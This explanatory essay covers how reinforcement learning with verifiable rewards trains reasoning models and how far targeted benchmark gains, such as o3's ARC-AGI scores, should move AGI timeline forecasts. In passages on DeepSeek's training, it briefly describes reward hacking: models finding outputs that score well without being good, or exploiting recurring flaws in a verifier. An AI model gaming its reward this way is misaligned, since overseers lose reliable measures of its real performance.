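# Whether success on a targeted benchmark should shorten AI timelines, and how far reinforcement learning generalises in reasoning models

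## How reasoning models are trained and what a timeline forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters rely on benchmarks for their timelines because scores are public and new ones appear often. But developers watch the same scores and can target a benchmark by choosing training data, rewards or computing power to raise their score on it. How much a targeted success should shorten a timeline depends largely on transfer, which means improvement on tasks that the developer did not train the model to do.

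The question became pressing on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (their working, in ordinary text) before they answer. At its most expensive setting, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on these puzzles. François Chollet, who designed them, called the jump surprising and important, but wrote in the same announcement that he did not think o3 was AGI. Some forecasters brought their dates forward, while others said they had expected such a result and left their dates unchanged. Judging between them requires knowing what the training rewards and which milestone each forecaster has in mind.

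### One step of training

Developers first train a language model to imitate a vast body of mostly human text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a verifier decides which attempts earn a reward, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The verifier can be a program, an answer key or another model acting as judge.

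OpenAI has said little about how it trains its reasoning models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the first of them, o1, mentions a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but gives no formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its account of a model called R1-Zero is the easiest to follow, because DeepSeek trained that model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy.

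For example, a model might receive a competition problem whose answer is a number, with an instruction to reason first and then give its answer in a marked place. It makes 16 attempts, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. In one attempt it may make an algebra mistake, and in another it may make the same mistake, identify it and start again. The verifier then compares each final answer with the answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (R1-Zero's training also rewarded using the required format, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) The verifier ignores the reasoning, so a muddled chain of thought that reaches the right number earns 1, while a nearly perfect one that goes wrong in its last line earns 0.

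The algorithm next turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each attempt did than the other attempts at the same problem. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The two successes and six failures cancel out exactly, as they always do. Other splits of the same eight attempts give quite different pushes:

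| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one of the eight attempts succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attempt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions where nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so a developer needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

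Finally comes the update. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × divergence

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the attempt. The objective increases when ρᵢ rises for an attempt with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip removes the incentive to move ρᵢ further in that direction once it has passed a set limit. The last term, with a small weight β, penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long run.

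Every token in an attempt carries the same advantage, so a useless digression in a successful chain of thought becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem. It takes a great many problems for training to favour the habits that go with success over those that were merely present, which is why training uses so many attempts. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 attempts across 32 problems in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

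*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimization. The previous standard algorithm needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. This method uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeekMath still took its scores from a trained reward model. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek switched to fixed rules because it had found that trained reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Researchers still use the same formula with a 0-or-1 reward, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

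During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The training set included competition mathematics problems with short checkable answers, like those on the AIME. The large gain in accuracy therefore shows how well RLVR works on the kind of task it rewards, but not whether the improvement transfers to other kinds of task.

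### Why mathematics and programming came first

Helen Toner argues in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers train reasoning models on mathematics and programming mainly because they can grade answers in these fields at scale. She also acknowledges that both fields reward step-by-step work and that code sells well. If a person has to mark every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to mark, and harder problems need markers who are scarcer and slower. With automatic checks, the limit is computing power, which the large developers were already buying.

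The training data for DeepSeek-R1, the fuller model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, fit this account closely. To train reasoning, the company used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program could mark the answers to all of them.

RLVR suits tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which Toner points out is a separate property from having a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance is a matter of fact, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single correct version, yet it suits RLVR better than the chemistry question because a candidate is easy to check against the list.

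DeepSeek's omissions support her argument. Whether a task suits this kind of training depends on how easily and quickly its results can be reliably checked. The company excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, even though a proof is either valid or invalid. It did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took so long to run, even though tests can show whether a repair works.

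A verdict that is easy to compute can still be unreliable. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds one time in four. A group of eight guesses would contain two correct answers on average, the same split as in the worked example, and the algorithm would reinforce each lucky guess at +1.73. The effect of lucky guesses tends to average out over thousands of questions, since the chains of thought behind them have little in common, but the effect of a recurring flaw in the verifier does not, because the model can learn to exploit it.

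Good verifiers also take work to build. The contest sites from which DeepSeek collected programming problems do not publish their test cases, so the company had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept the remaining tests that known wrong solutions failed.

The range of tasks that can be checked automatically can also expand. A proof checker can validate a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language. A second language model can grade nearly anything, but its grades may not track quality. DeepSeek used such learned judges to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. It said that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Much therefore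 depends on how far automatic grading can spread and how much skill carries over to work that can't be graded automatically, which are the two questions in Toner's title.

### From o1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 that December. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. When OpenAI put o3 on general release on 16 April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version differed from the one that produced the December score. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose main rivals are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The older models from 2024 and 2025 remain the better test case, because enough time has passed to compare what people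 concluded from their scores with what happened next.

### What a timeline is a forecast of

People usually quote a timeline as a single year, but a full forecast spreads probability over many years. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed a median of July 2032 when 1,741 people had entered forecasts. The same distribution put a 25% chance on a date before 28 November 2027 and another 25% on a date after December 2041. A forecaster can therefore shorten a timeline by moving the median earlier, or by raising the chance of a very early date while the median stays the same.

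The forecast year also depends on whether it is a median or an average. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, displays an expected year (an average) instead of a median, and one snapshot showed 2036. Part of the gap between the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts may come from different forecasters or different dates. But an average is also later than a median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as this one does.

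Timeline forecasts also differ in the milestone they predict. Metaculus requires a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a person. High-level machine intelligence is a more demanding standard, under which unaided machines must perform every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* takes the term to include robotics. A system might pass a long conversation test years before robots can do plumbing more cheaply than human plumbers.

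Half of the 421 people who answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers on AI, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. That is two years earlier than the Metaculus median for the other target, even though that target is easier. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior and inclined to short timelines. Who is surveyed can affect the forecast more than which milestone is being forecast. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), so some people answered before the o3 announcement and some after it, which further complicates the comparison.

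The automated coder is a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term for an AI system that could take over all the programming work at a leading AI developer. Programming is one of the fields where RLVR works best, so better programming scores are evidence of progress towards this milestone even if the gains transfer poorly to other fields. The same scores are much weaker evidence about high-level machine intelligence, which also covers work such as plumbing, nursing and running a company. Two forecasters who interpret a result the same way can therefore be right to change their dates by different amounts, if one is forecasting the automated coder and the other the replacement of all human labour.

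Forecasters often connect scores to milestones through the time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR popularised. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes for them. Its horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%.

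Hours of human work are easier to relate to a job than a percentage on a mathematics exam, and a forecaster can extend the trend to the length of task an automated coder would need to handle. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, so the horizon is itself a benchmark result on the kind of task best suited to reinforcement learning. Using it to date a broader milestone assumes that performance on other work will keep pace.

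## How much a benchmark score should move a forecast

A new benchmark result should change a forecast only to the extent that it was likelier on one view of the future than on another. Suppose that a forecaster is choosing between two hypotheses: AGI will arrive within a few years (short timelines), or it is decades away (long timelines). Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds:

odds of short timelines after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if timelines are short ÷ probability of the result if timelines are long)

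If both hypotheses predicted a very high score, the ratio in brackets is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A modest score can change the odds a good deal if only one hypothesis predicted it.

### Expected successes and surprising failures

When developers target a benchmark heavily, they are likely to succeed whether or not timelines are short. The table below uses invented probabilities for a forecaster who starts at 50% for short timelines. It compares a test that is a developer's main target for the year with a hard test that nobody has trained for.

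| Test | Chance of a pass if timelines are short | Chance of a pass if timelines are long | Belief in short timelines after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard and untargeted | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

A pass on the targeted test multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, which is barely enough to justify revising a forecast. A failure multiplies them by 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. On the untargeted test, a pass changes the odds more than a failure does.

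Despite this asymmetry, the forecaster should not expect the result to move her probability up or down on average. She thinks a pass on the targeted test has an 85% chance, so the small rise after a likely pass is balanced by the large fall after an unlikely failure. If she is certain that a developer will pass and knows that a pass would bring her dates forward, she should bring them forward now.

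Failure is also weaker evidence when something other than the model's ability could explain it. Faulty questions or a tight spending limit can make a capable model fail under either hypothesis, which moves the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

A benchmark score can rise a lot without surprising forecasters, as the AI Digest survey shows. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after the o3 announcement. The median respondent forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Someone who had made that forecast had almost no reason to change their timeline because of the result.

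The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs from real projects, was 80.9%, below the median forecast of 88%. Some respondents had expected rapid gains because developers optimise for this test. The shortfall was small, and Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to infer much from it. The largest surprise came on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Many respondents had expected developers to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, so part of their error was in predicting what companies would report.

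Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about timelines. Some people with long timelines also expect scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores track progress towards the milestone. Epoch AI cites this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. When two forecasters predict the same score, the result can't settle their disagreement, so they need evidence about how scores relate to work outside the benchmark.

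### A model of a targeted score

A simple model shows how much that relation matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured its quantities in these units. Write a model's score as

s = g + u + t

where g is general capability, u is skill specific to the tasks on the test, and t is the gain from targeting. Performance on tasks that the developer did not train is g + τt. The number τ (tau) is the degree of transfer: at τ = 0 the targeted gain stays on the test, and at τ = 1 all of it carries over.

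The forecaster sees s and wants to estimate g. Suppose that g, u and t are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The straight line that best predicts g from s then has a slope equal to the covariance of g and s divided by the variance of s. Since the three parts are independent, the covariance is just the variance of g, and the variance of s is the sum of all three variances. For normal variables this line gives the posterior mean exactly:

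estimate of g = mean of g + [V(g) ÷ (V(g) + V(u) + V(t))] × (s − expected s)

The forecaster divides the gap between the observed and expected scores among the parts of the score, in proportion to how uncertain they were about each part. Suppose g and u have means of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25, and the observed score is 2. If the developer did no targeting, t is zero and the estimate of g is (1 ÷ 1.25) × 2 = 1.6, so the forecaster attributes most of the high score to general capability.

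Now suppose the developer targeted the test, and the forecaster expects this to have added about 1 unit to the score, with a variance of 1. The expected score is now 1, so the surprise is 1, and the estimate of g is (1 ÷ 2.25) × 1 = 0.44. This is little more than a quarter of the estimate that the same score would give without targeting.

Part of the drop comes from subtracting the gain the forecaster expects from targeting. If she had known that gain was exactly 1 unit, her estimate of g would have been (1 ÷ 1.25) × 1 = 0.8. The rest of the drop comes from her uncertainty about the size of the gain, so a developer that disclosed how it had trained for a test would make its own score better evidence. A score of 0, which would not have changed the estimate without targeting, lowers it by 0.44 with targeting because the training should have raised the score.

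Transfer adds part of the targeted gain back. The estimate of t is its expected value plus its share of the surprise, 1 + (1 ÷ 2.25) × 1 = 1.44. Estimated performance on untrained tasks is therefore 0.44 + 1.44τ. If general capability had been growing by one unit a year, the estimates convert into months of progress as follows:

| Assumption | Estimated gain on untrained tasks | Months of progress |
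|---|---|---|
| No targeting | 1.60 | 19 |
| Targeting, τ = 0 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Targeting, τ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Targeting, τ = 0.7 | 1.46 | 17 |

A targeted success should move a forecast nearly as much as an untargeted one if transfer is strong, but about a third as much if transfer is weak. Two forecasters who agree on the score, the amount of targeting and every other number in the model can still produce forecasts ten months apart because they disagree about τ.

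The table measures gains from zero. A forecaster who expected the developer to target the test and believed that τ was 0.7 had already counted on 0.7 units of improvement elsewhere, so the score raises her estimate by only the remaining 0.76, or nine months. At τ = 0.1, the remaining rise is 0.49, or six months.

If the milestone consists of exactly the tasks on the test, the forecaster doesn't need to separate g from t and can count the full score of 2. A programming benchmark comes close to this for the automated coder milestone.

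### A jump or a faster pace

Converting the score into months assumes that it reflects a level shift, a one-time jump in capability after which progress continues at its old speed. A rate shift, which is a lasting change in the pace of progress, affects forecast dates quite differently.

Suppose a milestone lies 6 units away and progress runs at one unit a year. A level shift of 0.59 units brings the milestone forward by seven months, from 6 years to about 5.4. If the pace instead rises by a quarter, the wait falls to 4.8 years, a saving of more than 14 months. For a milestone only one unit away, the level shift still saves seven months, while the faster pace saves little more than two. A change in pace therefore matters most for distant milestones.

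A single score cannot distinguish a one-off jump from the first step of a faster trend, because the two look the same on the day of release. Rob Wiblin gives an example in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. Anthropic keeps an internal index that combines many benchmarks, and its Claude models had risen steadily on it for two years. Claude Mythos Preview then delivered about six months of progress in three. If that pace had lasted, AGI would have arrived in half the remaining time, but if it was a single jump, Anthropic had gained only three months.

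Over the next two months, as Anthropic turned the preview into Mythos 5, progress seemed to return to its earlier rate. Wiblin thinks the most likely explanation is that Mythos was a much larger model, trained sooner than the past trend in model size suggested. He expects similar jumps whenever developers train a new largest model. His evidence for a return to the old pace is weak, because it comes from two releases two months apart, but it made the more dramatic reading less likely. Someone who had halved their timeline on the day of the Mythos release would have had to reverse most of that change by the summer.

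### The general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which gives some support for inferring general capability from a single score. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. In the illustrative model, two untargeted tests that share only g would have a correlation of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so its variances are not grossly inconsistent with real scores.

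Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from differences in the models' release dates. Some benchmarks have results for models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations.

Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people more than a century ago and summarised it with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences across many tests. Researchers began looking for one in language models once there were enough capable models to compare, but their early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found one dominant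 factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. It is still unclear whether that factor indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have learned.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. It treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. The percentages depend heavily on which tests and models are analysed, so the rise from 65.6% to 75% is not evidence that models became more general.

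The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the single dimension to practical use. Benchmarks go out of date quickly: strong models all score near 100% on the old ones, and weak models all score near zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described a way to join them into one long scale. Their method gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

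score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A steeper slope means that a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that link their benchmarks. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady trend over time comes from the scores.

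A single number per model predicted benchmark scores fairly well. It explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

For the published index, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, but a gain from 100 to 110 is meant to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the assumed shape of the S-curve, and real-world usefulness may not rise evenly with the index. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

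### What correlations leave open

A correlation between benchmark scores across AI models shows how the models differ, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when a developer deliberately trains one skill. Similarly, pupils with good marks in French tend to have good marks in mathematics, but hiring a French tutor would be a poor way for a school to improve its mathematics results.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

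The illustrative model can reproduce both cases. Suppose first that nobody targets benchmarks A and B, and that the variances are the same as before. A model that scores one unit higher than another on A will, on average, score 0.8 units higher on B. Now suppose that every model has the same general capability, but some developers spend more than others and train equally hard on both tests. If the gain from that spending has a variance of 1 across models, a lead of one unit on A again goes with an average lead of 0.8 on B. If one of these developers then trains only on A and nothing transfers, its model might gain one unit on A but would gain nothing on B, where the correlation would have led a forecaster to expect a gain of 0.8.

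Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for signs of separate abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The leading component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, as a general factor should. A much weaker component was highest for models that were good at using computers and completing long tasks with tools, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models that best fitted the profile were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

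Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the Claude component was borderline significant. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if one general ability were enough for every task. That spending is still inconclusive, because specialised training might transfer well to other tasks.

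Ho and colleagues found similar traces of specialisation where their single number predicted scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. These deviations show that one number doesn't fully describe a model's abilities, but they don't measure τ. Measuring τ requires training a model in one domain and testing it in another.

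### The faster rise since 2024

The best score on the ECI has risen much faster since 2024. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the leading models without reasoning training. An earlier analysis that split the scores by date found a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards.

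The fitted lines also roughly separate a one-time jump in scores from a faster rate of improvement. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models began almost 5 points above the line for other models. By June 2026, the reasoning-model line had reached 162, while the other line, if extended, would have been near 144. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of this 18-point gap, and the faster pace accounts for the rest. At the old pace, gaining 18 points would have taken nearly three years.

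o3 looks less dramatic on this scale than it did on ARC-AGI-1. The index puts the released version 4.4 points above o1, and the later trend would give almost the same gain for the four months between the two releases. The comparison flatters the trend a little, since o3 helped to set it and OpenAI had announced the model months before releasing it. Still, a forecaster who watched the broad index would have seen the start of a faster trend, with o3 as one step in it.

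The evidence for a real acceleration comes from more than one method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, a separate straight line for reasoning models described progress best, with both a jump and a pace two to three times faster.

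The cause is harder to establish because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per question at about the same time, and the data can't separate their effects. When Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from the data, it fell in April 2024, five months before o1 was released. Their test for acceleration also gave false positives 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no acceleration.

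A more serious worry for forecasters is that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, the usual targets of RLVR. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting, and the measure showed no acceleration. Weak transfer would produce this result, but WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

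Averaging across many benchmarks helps correct for targeting, but how much depends on whether the targeted gains are independent. This matters for the ECI, which is usually defended on the grounds that it covers about 40 benchmarks across many domains and a developer cannot easily game them all. In the illustrative model, suppose that an AI system averages 2 across 40 tests, with an expected gain of 1 from targeting on each. If the size of the gain varies independently from test to test, the differences nearly cancel and the estimate of g is 0.97. If the same push raised all 40 scores together, averaging would not remove the shared effect, and the estimate is only 0.50, slightly above the 0.44 from a single test.

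Shared targeting is plausible for the ECI. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can make their models look more capable than they are by optimising for benchmarks. If the collection also comes to include more of what developers train for, the index will rise faster even when general capability is not improving any faster.

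A model that improves on dozens of tests in the index has become better at dozens of kinds of task, whether through one ability or many separate efforts. If it took separate efforts, though, progress will continue only while developers keep funding them, and it may not extend to work that nobody has trained for. The faster trend is therefore good evidence for earlier dates on milestones that resemble the benchmarks, but weaker evidence for earlier dates on milestones that cover all human work.

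Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what developers put into training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

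## What it means to target a benchmark: results from 2024 to 2026

A forecaster can ask how a developer raised its score even without seeing the training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at one task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise the score by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on more examples. Neither method has to make the system better at learning anything else.

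His example is a program that stores many situations, each with a good response. For a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. Developers can generate unlimited examples for a video game, so even this crude program could play the game well, but it would need just as many new examples for the next game.

People often infer intelligence from skill, which usually works when judging other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other subjects. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way. AI researchers sometimes complain that critics stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a computer can do it. Chollet replies that the intelligence behind a chess program lies with the people who wrote it, since they could have applied the same thinking to many other problems.

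He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, if two programs play chess equally well but one learned from a thousand games and the other from a billion, the first is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That weaker claim is enough for forecasting, because a system that learns new tasks efficiently will need less job-by-job preparation before it can do most human work.

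The definition also affects which tasks count as new. Researchers usually call a test question new if the model didn't see it in training. Chollet also asks whether the developer could have prepared for it. In the 1960s, for example, a programmer named Evans wrote software that solved IQ-test geometric analogy puzzles. The particular puzzles were new to the software, but Evans knew the type and had worked out how to solve it. A benchmark that combines dozens of tasks has the same weakness if developers know all the tasks in advance. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this weakness. He kept some of them hidden, and solving them takes little knowledge beyond what people are born with or learn very early.

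None of this matters when the task is itself the goal, as programming is for the automated coder milestone.

### The earlier dispute over chess and Go

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Chollet says that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games. A computer can play chess without the general abilities that people use to play it.

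Learning from data did not remove the problem. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a harder case for sceptics. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and reached a superhuman level in three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions of AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance through many specialised components and much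 accumulated knowledge of each field, but DeepMind's program improved when it stopped using centuries of human knowledge about Go.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists. He thought one more was poor evidence that a few such tools would be enough to run a whole economy. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but they disagreed about whether AlphaGo's simplicity was evidence about how people would eventually build a general AI.

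Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero were both narrow systems, but the method DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero was much less tied to Go. Developers could apply it to any game with clear rules in which both players see the whole board. Success on a targeted benchmark can therefore be weak evidence about what a model can do but stronger evidence about what its developer could do next with the same method, depending on how much work each new task takes.

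Later events partly supported each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models used a simple standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the side predictions the two men had made, concluded that Hanson had probably done slightly better.

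### From leaked answers to bigger budgets

Targeting a benchmark makes its scores least informative when the test questions get into the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 30 + 28 = 58%, but it would score only about 40% on fresh questions of the same kind. Test designers keep some questions hidden so that they can detect this difference.

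A developer can also train on other tasks from the same family, such as published puzzles in the same format. The model still has to solve new puzzles in the test, so its score is real evidence of skill. But it has practised the format and the kinds of rule that puzzle designers like. Testers can't detect this advantage with hidden questions, because those belong to the same family, so they need a new kind of task.

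Training on the same domain as the benchmark is a still broader form of targeting. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems may do well on a mathematics benchmark that its developer has never seen. This is good evidence of mathematical ability, but whether it is evidence of anything else depends on transfer, the τ of the illustrative model.

Developers can also raise a score without changing the model. They can let it think for longer, run it many times and choose among the answers, or write software, called scaffolding, that divides the problem into parts. The score then reflects the whole setup at a particular price, and people who use the model normally may get much worse results. Developers can combine these methods with any kind of training, so one result may involve several forms of targeting.

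Misreporting seems to be a smaller problem. Epoch AI reran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' own scores closely matched the new ones, though an accurate score can still result from heavy targeting.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The o3 result of December 2024 combined training on the same family of puzzles with a very large budget. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize then tested it on 100 hidden puzzles at two levels of spending. Four months later, it tested the version OpenAI had released to the public.

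| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December o3, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | – | $26 |
| December o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | – | $4,560 |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 (ARC-AGI-2) |

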